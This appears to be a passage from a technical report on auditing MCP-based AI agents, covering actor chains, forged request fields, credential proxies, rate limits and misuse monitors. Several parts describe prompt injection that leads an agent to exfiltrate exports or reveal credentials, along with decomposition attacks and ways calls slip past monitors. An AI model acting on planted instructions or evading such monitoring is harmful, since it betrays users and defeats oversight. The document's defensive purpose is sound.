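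*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token exchange has no common rules for keeping a chain intact over several exchanges. The IETF's *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026) describes the same gap for systems that use MCP. Both define six ways to carry the chain, some of which hide part of it from the services that receive it. These documents and McGuinness's are drafts, which lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. McGuinness's was due to expire on November 1, 2026, and Prasad's on December 17.

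According to McGuinness, many companies currently simply infer who is acting from the client ID, which identifies the program registered with the login service. That fails when one registered program runs many agents, as the support company's harness does.

Tool servers can also obscure where a request came from. Some forward the token they received to the next service instead of exchanging it for a new one. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids this, partly because the next service's log may attribute the request to the wrong source. Servers that pass requests on to another company's service may also use one fixed client ID there, so that company's log shows the same client whichever agent made the request.

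Even a perfect chain proves only that the login service allowed the agent to act for Ana, not that she asked for the upload.

### Agents that exist for seconds

Busy operators start a container when work arrives and remove it when the work is done, sometimes within seconds. An administrator can't create a password for each one by hand, and a shared password is another service account. With workload identity, the platform that starts each copy of a program checks which software it has started and where, then gives that copy a signed credential that soon expires. The copy can present this credential when it exchanges tokens, and McGuinness's draft accepts such credentials as the `actor_token`.

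How much this helps an auditor depends on what the credential names. If it names only the program, every copy of the support agent has the same identity. If it names the copy, say `support-agent/7f3c`, the log is more precise, but a week later that copy no longer exists. The auditor then needs the platform's own records to find out its version, when it ran and which run it was working on. Network addresses are less reliable identifiers, because the platform may give the address of Ana's container to Ben's a minute later.

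In Anthropic's Managed Agents, a new harness can take over after a crash, so one run may involve several copies. One copy might also handle several runs in turn. The log therefore needs separate IDs for the run and the copy.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (*Visibility into AI Agents*, 2024) expect investigators to face a similar problem over longer periods. An agent's effects may appear after it has stopped, and its user may start another with the same memory to continue the work. They suggest keeping logs well beyond an agent's lifetime and combining the logs of agents that continue the same work. They also warned that nobody had a way to tell when an agent had created a subagent. A harness that starts its own subagents can easily record this by getting each one a token whose `act` chain includes the parent. There may be no such record if an agent starts another by writing a script that calls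 a model directly.

### Fields that a client can make up

A tool server receives several other identifiers with a request, and most come from the client without a signature.

| Field | Who supplies it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` and `act` in a valid token | The authorization server | The issuer named these parties |
| Client's name and version | The client | Nothing without other evidence |
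| `traceparent` | The client | Which calls the client presents as one piece of work |
| User or agent ID in `baggage` | The client, or any service on the way | Nothing without other evidence |
| State handle | The tool server, and later the client | The caller knows the handle |

*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai, gives the example of a client that adds `"tenant": "admin"` and `"authenticated": true` to a request's `_meta` field. A server that trusted these values could give the client another customer's data. Akamai sells protection against such attacks, but anyone can confirm from the protocol that these fields are unsigned.

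An auditor can be misled in the same way if Ben's harness sends `user.id=ana` in its baggage and a server copies that value into its log. The log will then attribute Ben's upload to Ana. The server should take the user from the token and log it next to the trace ID. If someone then forges Ana's trace ID, her trace will contain a call made under another person's token, which an auditor can easily search for. This search doesn't work if everyone shares one service account, because the forged call looks like all the others.

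Trace IDs from a client are still useful when the company controls the harness, since a harness that hasn't been tampered with should not forge them. A gateway can also make baggage more reliable by deleting any incoming user ID and adding the one from the verified token. The services behind the gateway must then refuse requests that bypass it.

State handles need a similar check. The protocol's maintainers say a server must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. They recommend storing each item under a combined key, `<user_id>:<handle>`, with the user ID taken from the verified token. If Ben's agent presents the handle for Ana's exported file, the server looks under Ben's ID, finds nothing and rejects the call. The attempt still appears in the log under Ben's name, where a monitor can notice it.

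But this check does nothing if both agents use the service account, because they then have the same user ID. It can also block legitimate sharing, such as handing a basket to a colleague. Alexander compares handles to the IDs of Google documents, which anyone can see but only people with permission can open. A server that allows sharing needs a list of permitted users for each item. Its log should record both who created the item and who is using it, or an auditor may attribute a colleague's changes to the creator.

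### Credentials that the agent never sees

The single container in Anthropic's first version of Managed Agents also held customers' credentials, where code that Claude wrote could read them. Through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something Claude reads, an attacker could get Claude to reveal the credentials and then use them to start new sessions. Anthropic considered giving the agent credentials with narrower permissions, but that would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with them.

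In the current design, Anthropic stores the OAuth tokens for tool servers in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls a tool, the request and a token linked to the session go to a proxy. The proxy looks up the credentials in the vault and makes the call itself, so even the harness never handles them.

This is good for security, but it splits the evidence about who made a call between the proxy and the outside service. The proxy can determine which session a request came from, while the outside service receives only the stored credential. If that credential is for the company's account at the file-sharing site, the site's log will show two uploads by the company and won't mention Ana or Ben. If the vault holds Ana's own token for the site, the log may show an upload by Ana that looks the same as one she made herself.

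An auditor would then have to join the proxy's log to the site's. Anthropic's description of the design doesn't cover what the proxy logs. Matching entries by time is unreliable, so the proxy should log the ID that the site returns for each uploaded file, or the site should store the proxy's trace ID.

For Git, a system for sharing code, Managed Agents uses an access token to copy the code into the sandbox and sets up the connection so that Claude can send changes back without handling the token. The code host's log would attribute those changes to the token, and the auditor would need the session log to find the run behind them.

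### Proposals for agent IDs

Before MCP dropped sessions, Chan and colleagues had proposed an agent identifier that the company running the agent attaches to some of its outputs. In a request to a tool, the identifier could be a header. Designers would have to choose which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. For example, they might require one for a purchase but not for a web search. An attached "agent card" could list the agent's goal, permissions and tools, the people and companies responsible for it, and whether a user or another agent started it. Users who run agents on their own hardware could leave out both the identifier and the card.

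*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) separates the ID from the evidence behind it. Identity binding would link an agent's actions to a legal entity, such as Ana or her employer, and certification would give some assurance about how the agent behaves. The ID would hold this information. The link is useful even if that entity isn't solely to blame. For example, a manager who reviewed the agent's work may share responsibility.

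*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes three tokens. One identifies the user, another the agent, and the third, which the user signs, refers to both and authorises the agent to act. The third can include limits, an expiry time, a summary of the goal and an address where services can log what the agent does. A token signed by Ana would be stronger evidence that she had authorised the agent than one signed only by the login service. But she might approve a broad permission without reading it, and South and colleagues acknowledge that frequent approval requests lead people to do this. Nian and colleagues object that the scheme covers the moment of authorisation but not the rest of the run.

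The simplest proposal, from Kube Agentic Networking, is to put `user.id` and `agent.id` in the baggage that accompanies each request. Gateways would use these values for permission and rate-limit decisions as well as for tracing. Unless a gateway verifies the values, this approach has the weakness described above.

| Approach | What it identifies | Evidence behind the ID | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
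| Chan and colleagues | An agent, with optional details about its user and task | Mainly the word of the company running it | Proposal |
| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | An instance and a legal entity | Identity checks and certificates | Proposal |
| South and colleagues | A user, an agent and what the user allowed | Signatures from the user and identity provider | Proposal that extends OAuth |
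| Kube Agentic Networking | A user and an agent | None unless a gateway verifies the values | Proposal |
| Jones and colleagues | A user and the programs acting for them | The authorization server's signature | Published standard, with rules for chains still in draft |
| Anthropic's proxy | A session | A token linked to the session | In use in Managed Agents |

A company can already use token exchange with a separate actor name for each run. This requires no new standard if the company owns all the services involved.

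### Which earlier input led to the action?

Suppose one of the customer records that Ana's agent read contained a planted instruction to upload all exports to a certain address, and the agent followed it. The token on the upload correctly names Ana and her agent, and the trace ID correctly identifies the run, but Ana never asked for the upload. An auditor would have to look for the cause in the result of an earlier call, because no identity system will reveal it.

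*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find such inputs automatically. It argues that one action can have several explanations, depending on what the auditor asks. When an airline's agent cancels a booking, the decision may come from a rule about cancellations, while the booking number comes from the customer's message. The task therefore takes the visible history $H$, the action $a^*$ and a question $q$ in ordinary language. The answer is the step where the relevant information or rule first took effect, followed by the steps that carried it to the action.

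One benchmark has 1,396 questions drawn from simulated agent runs. The questions ask which policy an action was based on, where a value came from, how a failure spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.6 proposed the answers and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the cases they both examined.

The method uses small open models that read the history afterwards, so it needs no access to the model that acted. For a question about where the upload address came from, it compares the real upload with an alternative in which the agent doesn't commit to that address. It then measures how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) in the history affects the small model's preference between the two. Finally, it gives more weight to tokens related to the question:

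$$w_i(q) = a_i(q)\, e^{R(i,q)/\tau}$$

Here $a_i(q)$ is the token's effect on the preference, $R(i,q)$ is its similarity to the question, and $\tau$ sets the balance between them. The method adds up the weights in each step and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't rank highest just because of their length. Three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, the method picks it. Otherwise, another small model chooses from their top candidates.

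On 1,041 test questions, all about runs by GPT-4.1, the results were as follows:

| Method | Correct source | All intermediate steps exactly right | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models | 64.5% | 29.8% | 7.4 |
| One small model (Granite) | 57.3% | 30.8% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 30.1% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 26.7% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% | 27.7% | 36.9 |

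The small models do well for their size, but they still pick the wrong source about a third of the time. The comparison left out newer large models, such as the GPT-5.6 used for the annotations, so a stronger model might well beat the method. The times aren't directly comparable, because the group ran the small models on its own hardware and accessed the others over the internet.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the method responds to the question by changing only its wording and keeping the run and the action the same. They scored each ranking by the reciprocal of the correct step's position, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. The average was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague one, and 0.355 with one about a different aspect of the action. When they scored the rankings for that last question against its own correct answer, the average rose to 0.695. This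 is good evidence that the method ranks steps by their relevance to the question and doesn't just pick out prominent ones.

It did less well on an existing benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, where it found the exact step that caused the failure in 23.8% of computer-generated cases and 15.5% of hand-built ones. That beat the other methods tested, but random guessing scored 19.1% on the computer-generated cases.

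An auditor could use such a tool to decide which steps of a long run to read first. Liu and colleagues caution that it traces information through the visible history and doesn't show what happened inside the model that acted, and that it can't assign responsibility to a person. It also needs access to that history. The harness's log would include the planted instruction that Ana's agent read, but a tool server's log would lack the history to search if it recorded only the names and arguments of calls.

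## How do rate limits work when any server can receive any request?

A rate limit caps how many requests a caller can make in a given time. Unlike logs and identities, which help an auditor after an agent has acted, it restricts what the agent can do before anyone has looked. If a planted instruction tells Ana's agent to export every customer's records one by one, a limit of ten exports an hour leaves most of the records unexported when somebody notices. The Model Context Protocol's rules for tools (2026) require servers to limit tool calls, but let developers choose the number and whose calls to count together.

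Rate-limit hits can also help auditors spot unusual behavior. If a support agent normally exports two files a day and then requests an eleventh in one hour, that is worth investigating even though the server refused the request. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, requires the gateway to record every decision with its reason and to report each limit hit with the agent and tool involved. A server that returns the standard error, "429 Too Many Requests", without logging it discards this information.

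### The token bucket

Many services use a method called the token bucket. (These tokens are only a way of counting, and have nothing to do with access tokens or the tokens in a model's text.) The bucket holds at most $B$ tokens and refills at a rate $r$. Each call takes one token, and the server refuses calls while the bucket is empty. A caller can start with at most $B$ tokens and gains $rT$ more in a period of length $T$, so the number of calls $N$ in that period has an upper bound:

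$$N(T) \le B + rT$$

Suppose the company sets $B = 5$ and $r = 10$ an hour for exports, and its security team takes two hours to stop a faulty run. The run can make at most $5 + 10 \times 2 = 25$ exports. Without a limit, an agent that exported a file every two seconds would make 3,600. But the bound is only useful if each export is small. If one call can export the whole database, the company should limit the number of customer records exported instead of the number of calls.

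A token bucket stores only the number of tokens left and the time of the last update. Microsoft's draft instead uses a sliding window, which stores the time of each recent call and by default refuses a call if the agent has already made 100 in the past five minutes. This is stricter than a bucket of 100 tokens that refills over five minutes, which could allow 200 calls in that time. An agent could still make all 100 calls in the first second, although Microsoft describes the sliding window as free of burst spikes. Anthropic's *Rate limits* warns that the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, which prevents such bursts.

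Limits that reset at a fixed time are looser. Google resets its daily quotas for the Gemini models at midnight Pacific time, so a caller could use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after.

### Eight instances with eight counts

A stateless server stores no data between requests, but a rate limit depends on a count of earlier ones. The simplest solution is for each instance to keep its own count in memory. With a limit of 100 calls a minute and eight instances, a caller whose requests are spread evenly can make 800 calls a minute. If the operator adds four instances at a busy time, that rises to 1,200. In the support example, a limit of one export an hour for the service account would have allowed both exports, because Ana's went to instance C and Ben's to instance B.

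The operator could divide the limit of 100 calls a minute evenly among the eight instances, giving each 12.5. But some load balancers assign whole connections to instances, so a harness that keeps one connection open would send all its calls to the same instance. That instance would start refusing calls after the 12th in a minute, although the caller is allowed 100.

Random routing can spread calls too unevenly to prevent wrongful refusals when each instance enforces its own limit. Suppose a caller makes 80 calls in a minute, and the load balancer sends each one to a random choice of eight instances, each of which accepts 12. Each instance receives ten calls on average, but the chance that at least one receives more than 12 is over 80%. On average, the instances would wrongly refuse about four of the 80 calls.

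### Ways to share a count

| Method | Accuracy | Added delay | If the counter fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter | Exact, if checking and counting are one step | One trip to the store for each call | All instances lose the count |
| Periodically synchronised counters | Approximate | None during a call | Each instance continues with its last figures |
| Routing by caller | Exact while the set of instances stays the same | None | Callers assigned to that instance start again from zero |
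| Limit at the gateway | Exact with a single gateway instance | Little, if calls already pass through it | All callers lose the count |

With a shared counter and a limit of 100 calls, two instances could both read a count of 99 and each allow one more, so the store has to check and increase the count in a single operation. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) suggests reducing the delay of contacting the store by keeping connections open and sending several updates together. For services with several data centres, it suggests either regional stores that copy their data to each other or a separate count at each location. Separate counts rely on traffic from one internet address normally reaching the same location. That is reasonable for a person using a browser, but one customer's agents may run on two continents, and their calls would then be counted separately.

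Synchronised counters avoid querying the store, but they let some calls through over the limit. If an agent makes 20 calls a second and the instances exchange their counts every five seconds, about 100 calls could get through after the agent has reached its limit. With a limit of 100 calls a minute, the agent could make about 200.

Instances can also adjust their shares of the limit to match demand, so one that receives all of a caller's requests gets nearly the whole allowance. This kind of cooperation between limiters is a fairly old idea. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, by Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, describes limiters at several sites that together enforce one global limit on a cloud service's traffic.

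Routing by caller brings back the sticky routing that stateless servers were meant to avoid. An operator can limit sticky routing to the counting, so that any server can handle the call but first checks the one counter responsible for that caller. *The next generation of MCP* (Carey, 2026) recommends Durable Objects, small stateful servers from the network company Cloudflare, for applications that need coordinated state. The count behind an accurate rate limit is an example of such state.

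A gateway can apply one limit across several tool servers, which none of those servers could do alone. But a busy gateway runs as several instances itself, and then it needs one of the other methods. It also can't count calls that bypass it. Cloudflare notes that network proxies don't see calls to tool servers on the user's own machine or traffic outside the managed network.

The operator must also decide what happens when an instance can't reach the counter. Microsoft's draft requires the limiter to refuse calls after any error, so a broken counter stops every agent. If the limiter allowed the calls instead, an attacker could remove the limit by overloading the counter. A sensible compromise is for each of the eight instances to fall back to a limit of 12 calls a minute. They would temporarily refuse some legitimate calls, but together they could never allow more than 100 a minute.

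Some large services don't promise an exact limit. AWS's *Throttle requests to your REST APIs for better throughput in API Gateway* tells customers to treat its limits as targets rather than guaranteed ceilings. An auditor therefore can't use a configured limit of 100 calls as proof that an agent made no more than 100, and still needs the log.

### Whose calls to count together

A rate limiter counts calls together only if they share a value, called the key. Even an exact count is useless if the key groups the wrong calls.

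| Key | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Protocol session | A client that opens a session for every call gets a full allowance each time |
| Access token | A new token may bring a new allowance |
| Internet address | Many agents may share one, and an agent may change its own |
| Run ID | A client can make up a new one, unless the ID is in a signed token |
| User | All of one person's agents share an allowance |
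| Organisation | One faulty agent can use up everyone's allowance |
| Tool | Callers compete with each other |
| State handle | An agent can create another basket or file and start again |

Applying a rate limit to each user causes problems when one user runs several agents. Suppose Ana has five agents working at once and one gets stuck in a loop. It uses up her allowance, the server refuses calls from the other four, and the log shows only that Ana exceeded her limit. Raising the limit to suit five busy agents would let a single faulty one do five times as much damage.

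Using several keys at once avoids most of this. The company could allow five exports per run, ten an hour per user and 50 an hour in total, and require each call to pass all three checks. A faulty run would then stop after five exports without affecting Ana's other work. If the agent started new runs or made up new run IDs, it would soon reach Ana's hourly limit.

The spelling of a key matters too. Microsoft's draft requires gateways to standardize capitalization and remove surrounding spaces in agent IDs, so that `Support-Agent` and `support-agent` share one allowance.

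Counting requests by a handle can work well when the limit is meant to protect the resource that the handle identifies. OpenAI allows 300 requests a minute to add files to each vector store, a collection of documents prepared for searching, and counts them by the store's ID.

### Subagents and retries

A person rarely makes hundreds of calls a minute, but a harness can by starting subagents. If 20 subagents each make ten calls a minute, the run makes 200. A limiter that treats each subagent as a separate caller with a limit of 100 would allow all 200. If the subagents share their parent's run ID and the limiter counts calls by that ID, the run reaches the limit after 30 seconds. The limiter then refuses whichever subagent calls next, which may not be the one causing the problem, so the log should record the subagent as well as the run.

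Retries at several layers multiply the number of requests. If the client library makes up to three attempts at a call, the harness tries the library three times, and the model issues the same action three times, one intended action can produce $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ requests. OpenAI advises developers to turn off the library's retries if their own program already retries. It also counts unsuccessful requests towards the limit, so a client that keeps retrying may never get through. Clients should wait at least as long as the server's `Retry-After` header specifies, plus a short random delay. Without the random delay, 20 subagents that the server refused at the same time would all retry at once.

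The model's own retries are harder to control. MCP recommends that clients pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct its next attempt. If the server refuses Ana's upload with a vague error, her agent may look for another way to send the file. An error that states the limit and how long to wait gives the agent less reason to do this, but it may still try.

Under the new revision, a call that needs a person's approval reaches the server twice even when nothing fails. If the limit is one deletion an hour and the server counts both requests, it will refuse the deletion after the user has approved it. The server could instead count a deletion only when it goes ahead, with a separate limit on questions so that an agent can't flood the user with them. Microsoft's draft carries a similar risk because the gateway asks for approval of a sensitive call before it checks the rate limit.

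### Long and expensive tasks

Limiting the number of calls reliably controls a server's load only if each call requires roughly the same amount of work. But one call can now start a job that runs for hours. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could send such a call and disconnect at once, leaving the server to do the work. They recommend limiting the resources that background tasks can use.

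On average, the number of jobs running at once equals the rate at which they start multiplied by how long they last. An agent that starts ten jobs a minute, each lasting 30 minutes, will have about 300 running. A concurrency limit caps this number directly. The server adds one to a count when a job starts and subtracts one when it ends.

This count is harder to maintain than a token bucket. If a machine crashes while running a job, that job stays in the count, and after enough crashes the server will refuse all new work. Each entry therefore needs an expiry time that the running job keeps extending. A gateway must also read the tool server's reply to detect whether a call has become a long-running task, because the tool server determines this.

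Model providers set similar limits on work that customers submit in bulk. Google allows 100 batch jobs at once and caps the tokens waiting in the queue. OpenAI counts a batch job's input tokens against the customer's limit from submission until the job finishes.

Spending limits restrict expensive work of any kind, but the periods they cover can range from ten minutes to a month. Google's lowest paid tier has a limit of $10 in any ten minutes, where it applies. Anthropic's three standard tiers have monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000. A runaway loop could reach Google's limit within minutes but might run for weeks under Anthropic's highest cap. When a customer reaches its cap, Anthropic pauses all of that customer's usage until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit, so one faulty agent can stop the customer's other agents.

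Spending is also a poor measure of harm. Deleting a customer database may take a single cheap call, so destructive tools need their own limits.

### Limits on particular tools

A gateway has to identify which tool each call uses before it can apply a stricter limit to exports than to searches. It can now read this from the new headers. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced them, 9 of 11 popular rate-limiting products can use headers.

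The `Mcp-Method` header identifies the kind of request, such as `tools/call`, and `Mcp-Name` identifies the tool. A gateway can combine the tool's name with the caller's verified identity to count Ana's exports separately from her searches. Server developers can also have clients copy chosen arguments into headers. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that gateways can then set limits by region, customer or priority.

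However, a client can write the same tool name in two ways. The Model Context Protocol lets clients encode names that contain unusual characters, and a client could also encode an ordinary name, sending `=?base64?ZXhwb3J0?=` instead of `export`. A gateway that compared the raw text would count these as different tools, so the protocol requires gateways that inspect such headers to decode them first.

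A value can match in the header and body and still be false. If Ben's agent puts another customer's ID in both places, the check passes and the call counts against the other customer's allowance. The proposal requires servers to check such IDs against the authenticated user's permissions.

A tool's name may also reveal very little about the action. The protocol's example is a tool called `execute_sql` with a query that reads an entire table of users. A limiter that uses only the name would count that query the same as a query for one user.

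### What providers currently limit

As with the three largest model providers, none of the standard limits in Mistral AI's *Usage limits* or AWS's *Amazon API Gateway quotas* applies to a single agent run.

| Provider | Whose requests it counts together | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An organisation's, with optional lower limits for workspaces | Requests and tokens per minute, growth in usage, monthly spending, queued batch requests |
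| OpenAI | An organisation's and a project's | Requests and tokens per minute or day, growth in usage, monthly usage, queued batch tokens |
| Google | A project's | Requests per minute and day, input tokens per minute, spending per ten minutes, batch jobs |
| Mistral AI | A workspace's | Requests per second, tokens per minute and month, monthly spending |
| AWS API Gateway | All those to a customer's interfaces in one region | 10,000 requests per second by default, plus a burst allowance |

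Google applies rate limits per project, not per API key, so creating more keys doesn't raise the limit. OpenAI says it doesn't set limits for individual users. It advises developers to set their own, and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for users who exceed them. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, offers a per-user limit as well as a project-wide one (*Rate limits and quotas*).

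The standard limits are far too high to restrain one agent. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2. An agent that queries the model every five seconds makes 12 requests a minute, so more than 300 such agents could run before reaching the limit. Token limits also allow more input than their stated number, because Anthropic doesn't count input read from its cache. Most of the conversation that an agent resends can come from there. If 80% of the input is cached, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million. A company that wants to contain a faulty run has to set its own limits in the harness, gateway or tool server.

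Limits on growth are more useful for spotting trouble. Anthropic compares an organisation's usage of a model with its recent peak and refuses requests that would push usage more than a set amount above that peak. OpenAI advises customers who use over a million input tokens a minute to increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Both companies introduced these limits to manage capacity, but a thief who suddenly made heavy use of a stolen key could also trigger them. Anthropic returns the same general error for several kinds of limit, but includes a separate code for growth limits. Customers should log this code so that an investigator can tell a sudden jump from steady heavy use.

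An agent that stays just below a limit never triggers a refusal. OpenAI lets customers set an alert for sustained use near a limit, which would catch an agent working at nearly full speed but not one that exported a few customers' records every day for a month.

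## Can monitors detect anomalies when requests have no session?

A monitor has to compare calls that each look ordinary to detect an agent that stays below every rate limit. A stateless monitor evaluates each request or transcript alone. A stateful monitor also uses earlier ones, but without sessions it has to work out which are relevant, and any mistake in grouping them can cause a missed attack or a false alert.

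How much a stateless monitor misses depends on where it sits. At the model provider, the request that leads to Ana's upload normally contains the whole conversation, including the export, so the monitor only needs to examine that request. At the tool server, the upload arrives with only a file handle and a destination.

### One call, one run, many accounts

Some attacks are visible in a single call. Mooney's *MCP security risks*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, recommends searching tool arguments for characters that chain commands together, such as semicolons, which seldom appear in normal calls. Mooney's other rules flag sudden rises in calls or errors on one server, arguments that don't fit a tool's usual pattern, and sensitive tools called by new users or at odd hours. These rules need only the history of a tool, a server or a user, so they work without sessions. They might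 flag Ana's upload if nobody had ever sent a file to that address, but they would not connect it to her export.

In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much of each call a monitor needs to read. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The classifiers reached about 0.64 when they saw whole sessions of MCP calls but only the tool names, a hash of the arguments and the length of each response. When they also saw the text of the arguments and responses, they scored above 0.89, and the best reached 0.975. A gateway that logs only the new MCP headers therefore records too little for this kind of detection.

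Most of the attacks in that test changed what went into or came out of a tool but not the order of tools, so tool names were unusually uninformative. An attack that used an export followed by an upload would be visible in the tool names. The attacks also all targeted one model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the classifiers may have achieved their high scores partly by learning that model's habits. Zavrak did catch another common flaw, which is using the same tasks in both the training and the test data. This overlap raised the metadata score from 0.640 to 0.898, because the classifier had memorised which tools each task used.

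Other attacks become visible only across several accounts. Suppose a customer's record contains a planted instruction to upload exports to a certain address, and five employees' agents read it on the same day. Each run contains one upload to an unfamiliar address, which might belong to a new supplier. Five runs uploading to the same unfamiliar address are much harder to explain.

### Regrouping the calls

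Most methods for finding anomalies in logs assume that the entries are already grouped. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes dividing the log into sessions or time windows as the usual first step. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly count a log as covering an agent's execution only if it ties several events to the same run, which excludes records of isolated calls.

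Without a session ID, a monitor can group calls in several ways, but each can split one run across several groups or merge several runs into one group.

| Calls grouped by | Splits one run when | Merges separate runs when |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Subagents have their own accounts | Several runs share an account |
| Trace ID | The harness starts a new trace for each instruction | The harness keeps one trace open for several tasks |
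| State handle | The agent copies the data into a new file | Two runs work on one shared item |
| Time gap | The agent waits longer than the limit | Runs under one account overlap |
| Similar content | Parts of the run have little in common | Many people do similar work |

Splitting causes missed attacks, because a rule that looks for an export and an upload in the same group won't fire if Ana's are in different groups. Merging causes false alerts. Suppose the support team makes 20 exports an hour under the shared service account, and the monitor flags any upload made within 30 minutes after an export on that account. An average of ten exports occur in that time, so the monitor flags almost every upload.

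Web analysts have long used time gaps to separate sessions, but they never settled on one limit. *Access Patterns for Robots and Humans in Web Archives* (2013) grouped requests by internet address and browser type, then started a new session after ten minutes of silence. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (2014) notes that 30 minutes had become customary and recommends an hour for most things people do online. That recommendation rests on regular patterns in human behaviour, which agents may not share. Raising a limit such as MCPcat's 30 minutes to allow for slow jobs would merge more separate runs into one session.

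Analysts often can't tell how accurately they have grouped requests into sessions. *Improving Web API Usage Logging* (2021) gives the example of three requests from one application, where the second and third could each belong to the first request's session or to a new one. The log didn't show which, and there was no record of the true sessions to check the results against. A company that runs its own harness can test its grouping method for outside traffic by taking a day of its own calls with known run IDs, hiding the IDs, regrouping the calls with that method, and counting the mistakes.

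Combining keys reduces both errors. Zavrak's software links two calls within a session if text from the first call's response reappears in the second call's arguments. A monitor could apply the same test to a log that isn't grouped by session, where it would find shared file handles without being told which argument holds them. The test works less well for values that many runs share, such as a customer's name, so it is safer to also require that both calls have the same principal.

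Sessions also marked the end of a series of calls, at least in principle. Zavrak's classifiers classify a session only once it is complete, so they can help an investigation but can't stop an upload. Without an end marker, even an investigator has to decide how long to wait before treating a series as finished.

### Why most alerts are false

Even with perfect grouping, a monitor that looks accurate can produce mostly false alerts, because harmful runs are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million runs a day and ten of them are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It finds nine of the ten, along with about 5,000 harmless runs:

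$$\frac{10 \times 0.9}{10 \times 0.9 + 999{,}990 \times 0.005} \approx 0.0018$$

Fewer than one alert in 500 is a true positive. If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, the provider needs about 52 people working eight hours a day to find nine harmful runs.

A better detection rate hardly helps, since the monitor can find at most one more run. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are true |
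|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 0.18% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 47% |

Judging each call separately produces more false alerts. If each run has six calls, the monitor makes six million judgements a day, and the same 0.5% rate produces about 30,000 false alerts. If the errors are independent, these alerts fall on nearly 3% of all harmless runs ($1 - 0.995^6 \approx 0.03$). So a stateless monitor of single calls needs a false-alarm rate about six times lower than a monitor of whole runs to create the same workload, and it has less information for each judgement.

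A second check can remove many of the false alerts. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor reviews the 5,009 alerts, keeps 90% of the true ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones. That would leave 58 alerts, about eight of them true, and two or three people could investigate all 58 properly. The calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same harmless runs, many more false alerts will remain.

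Published detection scores often hide the problem of false alerts, because harmful cases are far more common in benchmarks than in real traffic. Zavrak cites a detector for OpenTelemetry traces that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. At a million runs a day, that would be about 667,000 false alerts daily.

### How much does history help?

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), an early test of stateful monitoring, compared checking prompts one at a time with checking a user's whole history. It introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a set of difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models usually refuse, and studied attackers who break such a question into smaller ones that look harmless. The paper's monitor scores each of a user's prompts, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and asks a language model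 whether these suggest misuse when read together.

With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when it saw single prompts to 0.86 when it saw the user's history. With Llama-Guard-3-8B, a smaller safety model trained on such attacks for the study, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The history therefore helped most when the judge was good at connecting separate pieces of text. False alarms still increased considerably when harmful prompts made up only a small part of a user's history.

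The design also assumes that the provider can trace every prompt to one user. Under the support company's service account, the 30 most suspicious prompts would come from the whole team, but the monitor would judge them as if one person had written them all.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated agent conversations. In some, a user spreads a harmful task over several instructions. On these, all nine models tested both ways scored higher when they read the whole conversation so far than when they read only the agent's latest message, with AUC gains of 0.033 to 0.089.

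History may not account for all of that gain, because the monitors with the full conversation judged the intent behind the tasks, while the others judged the agent's action. A third kind of monitor in the benchmark reads the full conversation but judges only the latest action. Its gain over the single-message monitors is smaller, between 0.023 and 0.066, but again appears on all nine models. The data are also synthetic. One model wrote all the agent's messages and the simulated tool results, and the harmful tasks came from an earlier study that had already found that history helps. Pramod and colleagues therefore say that their result confirms only the direction of the effect.

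What a monitor checks for can matter more than how much it reads. In another part of the benchmark, a tool result contains a planted instruction, which the agent follows in some runs and ignores in others. With the model Gemma 4, a monitor that assessed the intent of the whole conversation scored 0.521, barely better than guessing, because the planted text was present whether or not the agent followed it. The monitor scored 0.985 when it checked the agent's latest action against the same history. A monitor for Ana's run should therefore check whether the upload fits what she requested, because one that checks for anything suspicious in the conversation will also flag agents that read the planted instruction and ignored it.

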